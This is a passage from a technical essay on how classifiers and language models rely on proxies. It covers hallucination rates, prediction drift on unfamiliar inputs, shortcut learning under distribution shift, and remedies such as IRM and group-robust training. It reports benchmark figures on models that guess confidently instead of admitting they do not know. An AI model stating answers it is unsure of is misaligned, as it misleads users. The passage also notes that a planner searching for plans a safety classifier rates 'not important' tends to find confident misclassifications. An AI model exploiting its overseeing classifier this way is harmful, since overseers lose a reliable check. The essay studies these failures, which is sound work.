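The rate depends on when a model answers as well as on how accurate it is. For example, a model might face 100 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each of the first 60 and a 10% chance on each of the other 40. Its confidence on each question equals its chance of being right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The table shows its expected results under two policies.

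| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 58 | 42 | 0 | 100% |
| Answer only when 90% sure | 54 | 6 | 40 | 13% |

Guessing adds four right answers, so a benchmark that counts only those favours it, at the cost of 36 more wrong ones.

Hallucination rates differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. The lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard were 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a small model.

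Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to the other 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%, which suggests that a model can know a lot and still often fail to admit when it doesn't know.

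A developer can also reduce guessing without giving up accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. These figures are not directly comparable with the November ones, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy. When the benchmark first appeared, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

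None of these rates measures how well a model's probabilities match the facts. A model that guesses may have correctly given its answer a probability of 30%, then stated the answer without that probability. The rates also don't separate the effect of post-training from that of earlier training, because they describe finished models.

A test of "decision models" comes closer to what the fallback argument needs. These models choose from a fixed set of options and output a probability for each. Artificial Analysis scores each question as follows, where p is the probability of the chosen answer and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

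score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 68 points on average if it outputs 60%, but only 60 if it outputs 100%. For a given choice of answer, outputting the true probability of being right always gives the highest expected score. Training on such a score would restore the pull towards the base rate that right-or-wrong grading removes.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the drift to the constant guess

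In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs unlike the training data. Some of the shifts were artificial, such as added noise or blur. Natural shifts included sketches of objects for networks trained on photographs, skin images of patients from a different country, and product reviews by different customers.

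The researchers measured how unfamiliar the new inputs were by training a simple classifier to tell them from the training inputs and recording the average probability it gave to the correct source. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell them apart, and 1 means it always could. They then measured the distance between each network's predictions and the constant guess.

As inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved closer to the constant guess. This held for three loss functions and for both image and text networks. When all categories are equally common, the constant guess gives each one the same probability, but so would a network whose raw outputs shrank to zero. To separate the two explanations, Kang and colleagues trained other networks to predict a number and its variance, a measure of uncertainty. The predicted variance grew on unfamiliar inputs, which should happen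 if predictions move toward the constant guess but not if outputs shrink to zero.

Their explanation starts from what one layer computes:

σ(W · φ + b)

Here φ holds the features from the layer below, W the weights, b the learned bias terms and σ a fixed function. The drift then happens in four steps:

1. Training tunes W to the few directions in which the features of training inputs vary.
2. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so W · φ is smaller.
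3. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further.
4. Near the output, the bias terms dominate, and together they produce roughly the constant guess.

The researchers measured each part of this explanation. Signals from rotated or noisy images shrank in the later layers, and when the researchers set a late layer's features to zero, the remaining output closely matched the constant guess. The explanation also fits Rubruck and colleagues' finding that bias terms help networks learn the constant guess first.

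The last step may fail for a rare target. In a simplified type of network, Kang and colleagues proved that the learned bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the constant guess only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. In the running example, most of the eleven important changes might lie near the boundary beside a similar number of unimportant ones. The network's output would then drift to a probability far above 0.1%. None of the datasets in the study had a yes-or-no target with so few positive cases.

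### When the constant guess is cautious

Kang and colleagues used the drift towards a constant guess to make networks decline to answer when they were likely to be wrong. A correct classification earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining earned 0. They trained a network to predict the points for each option. With ten equally common categories, choosing any one category earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, so a network that always predicts the averages would decline. As they added noise to the images, the predictions moved towards these averages and the network declined more often.

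A standard classifier that always chose its most likely category, and so never declined, scored much lower on heavily shifted images than the network that predicted points. This is a weak comparison, because the classifier's user could have declined whenever its highest probability fell below the break-even point of 80%. The researchers also tested a classifier with a threshold for declining, which they calibrated on the shifted images. This set the upper limit on performance, and the network that predicted points came fairly close to it without seeing any shifted images in advance.

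For rare dangers, however, the drift makes a system less cautious. People who check every change with a predicted risk above 0.5% would check a familiar big change at 1%, but let an unfamiliar one through if its prediction had drifted to the constant guess of 0.1%. Predicting expected losses instead of probabilities would not necessarily help. If missing an important change is 200 times as bad as doing a check, the average loss from letting a change through equals 0.22 checks, so a system using the constant guess would still let it through. It would check the change only if a miss were more than about 900 times as bad as a check, or if the training data contained a larger share of important changes.

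### When networks become more confident instead

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered images of digits to mislead a network, its predictions moved away from the constant guess, and the signals inside it grew stronger. The same happened when they added scattered bright and dark pixels to photographs of faces given to a network that predicted age. Its predictions rose as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned uneven texture as a proxy for wrinkles. If so, the noise strongly triggered this proxy, and the network relied on it even though the texture no longer indicated wrinkles.

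Other work predicts confident errors far from the data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, a paper from September 2026, review a proof by Hein and colleagues for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions, and in each region its raw output is a linear function of the input. The outermost regions have no outer edge. If an input moves away from the data in a fixed direction, the raw output eventually changes at a constant rate s with the distance t, and the probability approaches:

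1 / (1 + e^−(s·t + k))

Here k is a constant. With s = 0.5 and k = 0, the probability is 73% at a distance of 2 and 99.995% at a distance of 20. Nothing in the training data supports the second figure, which comes only from extending the last straight line the network fitted.

Rocha and colleagues say that both patterns occur, but in different settings. They expect outputs to drift to the constant guess when inputs have many dimensions, when layers rescale their signals, or when the output is a set of probabilities. They expect outputs to grow without limit when a network predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs without rescaling. In one experiment, they trained a network to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, while the correct answer is 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 had outputs that kept growing in both directions. The other network's output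 returned to its output bias on one side, where all its units had switched off.

This division does not determine how confident a classifier will be. A probability is bounded, but it can still approach 100%, as Hein and colleagues proved. Rescaling also seems unnecessary for the drift, since Kang and colleagues saw signals shrink similarly in networks with and without it. Both papers' results fit a simpler condition. If an unfamiliar input weakens the signals that the trained units respond to, the bias terms dominate the output, whereas stronger signals make the network more confident.

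Either failure can be hard to notice. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant guess more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an absurd one. Comparing several networks does not always reveal the problem, since ensembles in their tests were confidently wrong on inputs far from the training data. Minderer and colleagues found that image models also became less well calibrated as they corrupted the photographs more heavily, though newer model families deteriorated more slowly.

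### Which inputs get which prediction

Applied to a change that is big, these findings suggest the following outputs.

| Situation | Likely output |
|---|---|
| Familiar change, network has learned size and has not overfitted | Proxy guess, about 1% |
| Familiar change, network has learned nothing useful yet | Constant guess, about 0.1% |
| Familiar change, network has memorised its training cases | Often a confident error, near 0% or 100% |
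| Unfamiliar change that weakens the network's signals | Drift towards the constant guess |
| Unfamiliar change that strengthens them | Often a confident error |

The proxy guess is the expected output in only one of these situations. Familiar inputs whose correlation with the target has changed are a separate case, because the inputs themselves are not unusual for the network. For unfamiliar inputs, the fallback argument holds only if the network keeps responding to size while its other signals fade. Kang and colleagues compared predictions with the constant guess, not with a proxy guess, so their results don't show whether this happens. A researcher could test this by grouping unfamiliar inputs by the proxy and comparing each group's average prediction with its base rate.

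The exceptions matter most for the use that the Arbital commenter had in mind. A planner that searches for plans with a low predicted chance of being important does something close to what Kang and colleagues did to the digits. It is more likely than chance to find inputs that the classifier confidently labels "not important", so the drift observed on sketches and blurred photographs is poor evidence about the plans the planner would propose.

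## What happens when the correlation changes after training?

The proxy guess still beats the constant guess when the proportion of big changes shifts, or when important changes become more or less common overall. But it can do much worse than the constant guess if the relationship between size and importance shifts. Trained networks fail in the same way when a proxy they learned stops predicting the target. Several training methods reduce these errors, but each needs information that an ordinary training set does not contain.

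### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift can change any of three things:

1. The mix of inputs. For example, half of all changes are now big, but 1% of big changes are still important.
2. The frequency of the target. Important changes are now ten times as common, but ten in eleven of them are still big.
3. The link between proxy and target. The ten important big changes are now small ones, so no big change is important.

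Researchers often call these covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. The table gives the total log loss of both guesses on 10,000 new changes. The probabilities are the same as in training, so one guess is 0.1% for every change, and the other is 1% for big changes and 0.01% for small ones.

| Situation | Constant guess | Proxy guess |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in training | 124 bits | 95 bits |
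| Half of all changes are big | 513 bits | 412 bits |
| Important changes are ten times as common | 1,097 bits | 811 bits |
| All ten important big changes become small | 124 bits | 160 bits |

In the second row, the base rates within the two size groups still hold, so the proxy guess still gives the best single probability for each group. Since the constant guess cannot do better in either group, it cannot do better in any mix of the two.

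In the third row the stated probabilities are wrong, since about 9% of big changes are now important. The proxy guess still leads. For a change of size s with outcome y, its lead in bits is:

log₂ [P(y | s) / P(y)] = log₂ [P(s | y) / P(s)]

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The proxy guess's average lead over the constant guess is 2.6 bits among important changes and just above zero among unimportant ones. Neither average can be negative, so a change in the target's frequency alone cannot put the constant guess ahead. Anyone who learns the new frequency can also correct the proxy guess by multiplying its odds by the factor by which the target's overall odds have risen. Here that factor is about ten, which turns a guess of 1% into 9%.

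In the last row, all eleven important changes are small, and the proxy guess gives each of them a 0.01% probability of being important, for a loss of 13 bits each. The constant guess, which ignores size, does better here, and it pulls ahead once five of the ten important big changes have become small. No measurement on the training set or on held-out cases from the same source could have revealed this problem in advance.

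A learned classifier is less safe than the proxy guess even when only the mix of cases changes, because the fallback argument compares averages. Suppose the nine important laboratory changes are all big. The earlier classifier that looked only at location then does better than the proxy guess on big changes and worse on small ones. If big changes become ten times rarer, the classifier's loss is 36 bits and the proxy guess's is 24. The argument holds under a new mix only if the classifier does at least as well as the proxy guess in each group separately.

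The kind of shift also depends on which features a predictor uses. If more of the big changes take place in laboratories, a larger share of big changes will be important, even though the same kinds of changes are important as before. For a predictor that uses both size and location, only the mix of inputs has changed, but for one that uses only size, the relationship between size and importance has changed.

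Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, prove a bound for linear classifiers that separates these effects. They assume that some combinations of features, the stable ones, keep a fixed relation to the label. For a classifier with weights w, the risk (expected loss) after the shift then satisfies:

risk after ≤ risk before + C(w) + ρ · ‖w_U‖

C(w) is the effect of a change in the mix of stable features, ρ is the size of the shift in the unstable features, and ‖w_U‖ is the weight the classifier puts on them. An ordinary test measures only the first term on the right.

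### Coloured digits with the colours reversed

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a test in which the correlation between colour and label reverses after training. They labelled handwritten digits by whether they were below 5, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape could predict at most 75% of them. They also coloured each digit red or green. They trained on two environments, which are data sources that can differ in how colour correlates with the label. Colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment.

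| Classifier | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Colour alone (calculated, for environments of equal size) | 85% | 10% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The network had a lower loss than the colour rule both before and after the reversal, so it met the fallback argument's standard throughout. After the reversal it still did far worse than a coin flip, which was possible because the colour rule's own loss had risen so much. Assigning 85% probability to the answer the colour suggests gives a loss of 0.61 bits per image on the training mix and 2.49 bits after the reversal, while assigning 50% to each answer gives 1 bit in both cases.

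Better image features have not removed the problem. Bai and colleagues repeated the test with features from CLIP, a network already trained on a large collection of images and captions. A linear classifier trained on those features scored 17.0% after the reversal. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2019 figure, but the cause is probably the same. The features describe both colour and shape, and colour still predicts the training labels better than shape does.

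### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In medicine, the proxy can be the hospital where an image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Networks could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images.

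The researchers calculated how well a classifier could predict pneumonia using only the hospital as a proxy. They used the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking images by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. The trained network reached 0.931 on new images from the two hospital systems it was trained on, but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. When the researchers resampled the data so that pneumonia was equally common at both training sites, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those sites.

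*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found similar behaviour in networks that detected COVID-19. The networks responded partly to text markers at the edges of the images and to the patient's position, and they did much worse on images from new hospitals.

The same weakness appears with written medical cases. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses. Some training cases included an early suggested diagnosis, which was correct 70% of the time. On new cases without a suggestion, the model was right 65.8% of the time. Adding a misleading suggestion to the same clinical evidence cut this to 37.0%. A model that always followed the suggestion would have scored zero, so this one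 had learned something from the evidence but still gave the suggestion a lot of weight.

### Word overlap in pairs of sentences

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. If every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the answer is usually yes. But "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge".

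In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the pairs in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise implied the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261, so a classifier that always guessed implication would be right for 89% of them. The 261 exceptions were weak evidence against the overlap rule, because in 133 of them the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, and a network could handle those with a second shortcut about negation.

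The researchers wrote HANS to test what networks had learned. It has 30,000 sentence pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but the premise implies the hypothesis in only half of them. They tested four networks trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best available and scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. All four were almost always right when the premise implied the hypothesis, but most of their scores were below 10% when it did not. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. People recruited online averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and did equally well on both kinds of pair, so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain the pattern.

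The proxy guess also does worse than the constant guess on HANS. Its average log loss is about 1.7 bits per pair, compared with about 1.1 for a constant guess of one third, the share of implied pairs in MNLI.

More pretraining has helped with this proxy, but not with one in another task. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar network with more pretraining, on MNLI. Overall accuracy on HANS was 52.4% for BERT, close to chance, and 74.5% for RoBERTa. When the task was recognising toxic comments, both networks associated mentions of demographic groups with toxicity, which lowered their worst-group accuracy. RoBERTa's was 55.7%, about three points below BERT's.

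A large pretrained network can also learn the overlap shortcut from later training. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) gave the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2 additional training data in which full overlap always meant implication. Its accuracy on misleading overlap pairs fell towards zero. Unfiltered data written by another copy of the model did not consistently have this effect. In those data, overlap correlated with implication only slightly more strongly than in MNLI.

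### Equal test scores, different rules

Training data underspecify a task when several rules fit the data equally well but disagree on other cases. Held-out data from the same source underspecify it too, so testing a network on them cannot show which rule it has learned.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples that fit two rules equally well. Each example gave two numbers and an answer, such as 15 and 19 with the answer 17. Adding two to the first number and subtracting two from the second both give that answer. After training, they tested the model on pairs for which the two rules give different answers. It added two to the first number 65.3% of the time and subtracted two from the second 34.7% of the time.

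Two predictors that nearly tie in training can differ widely once the correlation changes. In the running example, the location classifier takes 92 bits on the training distribution and the proxy guess takes 95. Another 10,000 labelled changes could not reliably separate them, since chance would move the difference by more than three bits. Once the instruments leave the laboratory, the location classifier takes about 150 bits and the proxy guess still takes 95.

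For the same reason, a classifier can score well on a test while relying on an unexpected proxy. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network to recognise lipstick in photographs of celebrities, and it reached 90.8% accuracy on new photographs. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points when they replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, but by 27.2 points when they replaced the eyes instead. The network had learned to rely mostly on the eyes, presumably because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up.

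Networks with the same design and training data can still differ if their training starts from different random numbers. For one of the training methods that Ravuru and Srivastava compared, the scores from three runs of BERT had a standard deviation of 0.15 points on MNLI and 2.9 points on HANS.

### Training for the worst group

Group-robust training changes what the learner minimises. Engineers divide the training cases into groups, usually one for each combination of label and proxy, and the learner minimises its loss on whichever group is doing worst:

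minimise over f: max over groups g of R_g(f)

Because the largest group no longer dominates, the learner cannot reach a low loss while doing poorly on the cases where the proxy is wrong. Using CLIP features of the Waterbirds photographs described earlier, Bai and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 52.7% with ordinary training and 79.8% with GroupDRO, a method of this type.

Group-robust training helps only if the network can learn something better than the proxy. Suppose a learner can tell changes apart only by size. If it gives big changes a probability p of being important, its loss is −log₂ p on the important ones and −log₂ (1 − p) on the others. The larger of these two losses is smallest at p = 50%, and the same holds for small changes. Group-robust training would therefore make this learner give every change a 50% chance of being important. Its loss on the training distribution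 would then be 10,000 bits, compared with 95 for the proxy guess. The fallback argument is about learners like this one, which cannot get beyond the proxy. For them, group-robust training removes the useful information the proxy provides as well as the risk of relying on it.

Engineers also need to know the proxy and label it for every training case. If they define the groups by environment instead, robust training protects only against blends of the training environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out. In any blend of the two digit environments, colour matches the label 80% to 90% of the time. The reversed digits, where it matches 10% of the time, are well outside that range, and GroupDRO scored only 30.9% on them in tests by Bai and colleagues.

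Other methods guess the groups. One common approach trains an ordinary network, gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong, and trains again. This assumes the errors are mostly cases where the proxy misleads. In the running example, a network that makes the proxy guess would label all 10,000 changes "not important". Its errors would be the eleven important changes, and ten of those support the proxy. Giving all eleven extra weight would strengthen the link between size and importance.

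Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, report that such methods often misclassify minority cases as majority ones, and that engineers usually tune them on validation data with group labels, which still requires someone to know the proxy. Their method uses the fact that networks learn simple features first. They prove that, early in the training of a two-layer network, a proxy's contribution to the output grows in proportion to how much more often it appears in one class than in the other. Cases that fit a strong proxy therefore separate from the exceptions within the first few passes through the data. The method clusters the outputs at that point and samples more often from the small clusters. It can run without group labels, but the proof applies only when the majority group is much larger than the minority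 and the proxy is a strong feature.

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search for proxies. A language model proposes surface patterns in the training texts and writes each one as a small true-or-false program. The system keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate samples. It then edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and checks whether the trained network's prediction changes. Retraining BERT's last layer with groups built from these patterns raised its worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 59.0% to 71.8%. This is about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with groups labelled by people.

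The search found patterns for six of the eight demographic groups in the dataset but not for "male" or "female", and it can only find proxies that someone could write as a short program. No single remedy worked best on both tasks. Retraining the last layer gave no improvement on HANS. The best method there was to train a second model on the proxies alone and give less weight to the examples that this second model predicted confidently. This raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%.

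### Penalising links that vary

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, needs no label for the proxy. It needs at least two training environments in which the proxy's link to the target differs. The practical version minimises:

Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (∂R^e(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

R^e is the loss in environment e, Φ is the network's raw output, and w is a number that multiplies it. The derivative shows whether making all predictions more or less confident would lower the loss in that environment. If so, training adds a penalty, weighted by λ, to the objective.

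The coloured digits show how this works. Suppose that a network gives the colour's answer 85%.

1. In the environment where colour is right 90% of the time, the network is not confident enough, and the derivative is −0.087.
2. In the environment where colour is right 80% of the time, it is too confident, and the derivative is +0.087.
3. In the pooled data the two cancel, so ordinary training sees no fault. Their squares add up to 0.015.
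4. A network that gives the shape's answer 75% is correctly confident in both environments and pays no penalty.

Summed over the two environments, the colour rule's loss is 0.28 (in natural-log units) lower than the shape rule's. The penalty therefore outweighs the advantage of colour only when λ is above about 19. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) found a similar dependence on penalty strength in a similar digit task, where networks trained with penalties approached the performance of digit-only networks, each penalty at its own strength.

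With IRM, accuracy on the reversed digits rose from 17.1% to 66.9%, while accuracy in the training environments fell from 87.4% to 70.8%. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues found the same trade-off in text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026). On each of three datasets, they tested three ways a shortcut can arise, and reversed or removed the training correlation in the test data. IRM beat ordinary training on the test data in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did worse on the training distribution, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. They trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language network, so the results may not carry over to networks trained in full.

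IRM also worked on a correlation that the researchers had not inserted. Short biographies reveal both gender and profession, and the two correlate. When that correlation was reversed after training, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with IRM. However, the researchers had resampled the biographies so that the correlation differed between environments. If the correlation is exactly the same in two environments, IRM's penalty cannot detect the proxy, and IRM reduces to ordinary training.

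IRM has done less well in other tests. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), it did no better than ordinary training on another set of coloured digits, although removing the colour worked perfectly. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical penalty failed most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one. According to *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), IRM and a related penalty performed poorly on collections of real images. In those collections, the environments are different image sources, and nobody has arranged for the proxy's link to the label to vary between them.

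The necessary variation is hard to detect when the target is rare. If engineers split the running example into two environments, each has about five important big changes, give or take two. Even if the link differed between the environments, the difference would be hard to tell from chance.

Discarding an unstable feature can also be a mistake. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) describes a version of the digit task in which colour actually influences the label, by an amount that varies between environments. Its method models the environments explicitly instead of suppressing colour, and came closest to the best possible accuracy. Size may be this kind of feature, since the size of a change could be part of why it matters.

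### Data that break the correlation

The most direct remedy is to add training examples in which the proxy and the target disagree. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. Most of the networks then did very well on new HANS pairs, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same.

The benefit did not always extend to constructions that the researchers had left out of the extra data. In one test, the extra data included passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis, but none that did. BERT then got every passive pair wrong when the premise did imply the hypothesis. It may have replaced the rule "overlap means yes" with "a passive premise means no".

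Bai and colleagues used pairs of inputs that differ only in something that should not matter, such as the same digit in red and in green. Their method has three steps:

1. Subtract one feature vector in each pair from the other.
2. Find the directions in which these differences vary most.
3. Remove those directions from the features of every training case, then train as usual.

With 256 pairs, accuracy on the reversed digits rose from 17.0% to 67.9%. Combining the method with seven other training objectives gave accuracies between 67.6% and 70.3%. An earlier method that also explicitly removes colour averaged 68.5% over three colour environments, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). Both methods came fairly close to the 75% ceiling.

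The pairs must cover every proxy. In photographs of cars where both the background and a nearby object correlated with the type of car, worst-group accuracy was 20.4% with ordinary training, 56.7% with pairs that varied only the background, 43.8% with pairs that varied only the object, and 71.9% with the same number of pairs split equally between the two. Background pairs alone also made the classifier more vulnerable to the object proxy, lowering accuracy from 76.0% to 68.4% when only the object was misleading.

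People can also supply the missing information in words. Gao and colleagues wrote one sentence describing the intended rule and another describing the misleading one. Training rewarded the model for predicting the right answer after the first sentence and penalised it for doing so after the second. When the intended rule was to use the first number, accuracy on the ambiguous arithmetic task rose from 65.3% to 96.3%. But describing a proxy does not always stop a network from using it. In the task with misleading diagnostic suggestions, accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 45.2%, far below the 68.2% that the same model scored without the suggestions.

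### Several hypotheses and fresh labels

When nobody knows which feature is the proxy, engineers can keep several classifiers that fit the training data equally well. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, did this for networks that adapt to new images without labels. Such a network adjusts some of its parameters to lower its entropy, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. On heavily blurred photographs, five runs of one method ended with entropies between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy scored only 34.6%, so choosing the most confident network would have worked poorly.

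The researchers instead adapted several copies at once, pushed them to differ from one another and combined their predictions. This improved on the best existing methods by 1 to 4 percentage points. The gain is modest because, without labels, there is no way to tell which copy is right. If every copy relies on the same proxy, their combined prediction relies on it too.

Labels from the new distribution can show which hypothesis is right, and they are most useful where the hypotheses disagree. The location classifier and the proxy guess give very different probabilities to big changes outside the laboratory and to small changes inside it. If big changes are equally common in both places, these cases make up 1,400 of the 10,000 changes. After the instruments move, a person who labels these 1,400 will find about ten important changes among the big ones outside, where the location classifier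 predicts 0.2. This method doesn't require anyone to know in advance that location was a proxy, but it does require one of the hypotheses to be right about the disputed cases.

Fresh labels can also show that the proxy guess itself has failed. Someone who labels 300 big changes and finds none important has good reason to doubt the old link, because if 1% of big changes were still important, a sample of that size would contain no important change only about 5% of the time. Finding the important changes takes more labels. Eleven of them are now among 9,000 small changes, so a person who labels small changes at random will need about 750 labels, on average, to find the first.

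## Do large language models, and classifiers built on them, still use proxies?

Large language models and the classifiers built on them still use proxies. Pretraining on general text often makes a hard concept learnable from a few labeled examples, but it also makes new proxies easy to learn, such as whether an answer agrees with the user.

### What pretraining does to the cost of a concept

On the compression account, pretraining should let a network switch from a proxy to the target concept with fewer labeled examples, because the features it has already learned shorten the target's description. In the earlier example, a complex rule of 2,000 bits overtook a simple rule of 100 bits after 9,500 examples. If pretraining shortened the complex rule to 300 bits, that rule would overtake the simple one after 1,000 examples.

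The saving in labelled examples could be larger for "important change". If the full concept takes a million bits more to describe than size does, a network needs about 105 million labelled changes to learn the concept rather than size. If it takes only a thousand bits more, the network needs about 105,000 labelled changes, about 116 of them important.

Pretraining shortens the description of the target, but this does not help when a proxy fits the labels equally well. It also shortens the description of some proxies. A small network trained from scratch can pick up colour or length, but it cannot recognise role-play or predict a person's opinion. A language model can do both, so it can use either as a proxy.

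### From easy questions to hard ones

People label easy cases more reliably than hard ones, so engineers would like to train on easy cases alone. This also tests for proxies, since a model that has learned something that works only on easy cases should fail on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, ran the test on school and college science questions, general-knowledge trivia and maths problems. They measured the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data also provides:

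(easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

The three terms are accuracies on hard questions after training on easy questions, after no training, and after training on hard questions. If they were 58%, 50% and 60%, training on easy questions would recover 80% of the gap between no training and training on hard questions.

Llama-2-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, usually recovered between 70% and 100%. Ten worked examples in the prompt were often enough. The model can hardly have learned new science from so few examples, and Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples instead drew out knowledge it already had.

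Recovery declined as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, the model recovered 74% with examples from 8th grade (age 13 to 14) and 57% with examples from 3rd grade (age 8 to 9). Easy data could also be the better choice when the labels on hard data contained more mistakes. In one test, a model trained on easy questions with 10% wrong labels did better on hard questions than one trained on hard questions with 20% wrong labels. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that some test questions had appeared in the pretraining text.

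Later work found less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated questions by how thousands of language models had answered them, using a standard model from educational testing:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

Here θ_j is the ability of the model and β_i the difficulty of the question. These difficulty ratings were only weakly related to human measures such as school grade, so a set of questions that people call hard may include many that are easy for models. The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Most gains were on neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were further apart, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the same model without the extra training.

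The two results are partly compatible because they measure different things. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model that had only been pretrained, and compared easy data with hard data. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, and measured how much further training improved them. Such models may have little knowledge left that a few more examples could draw out. On one set of school science questions, training on any difficulty level produced almost no improvement.

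A model may learn a method that is tied to the format of its examples. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every training method improved results on harder problems in the same format, but transfer to another representation of the same procedure was close to zero or negative. Ordering the training data in two stages restored much of that transfer.

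Labels for easy tasks are not always the best substitute for good labels for hard ones. *Guiding Through Complexity* reports that solutions to hard maths problems could be better training data than correct solutions to easier subtasks, even when 90% of the hard solutions ended in a wrong answer. The severity of the errors mattered more than the number of wrong solutions. With the same share of wrong final answers, accuracy on one benchmark changed by up to 30% depending on how many steps were wrong.

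### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produced, and ends up more accurate than the weaker model. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models related to GPT-4. They measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

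(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

On 22 language datasets, a GPT-4 model with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered varied more and was close to zero with the weakest supervisors. When the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, the strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

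The researchers then added a term to the loss that favoured confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the median recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did not work in every setting.

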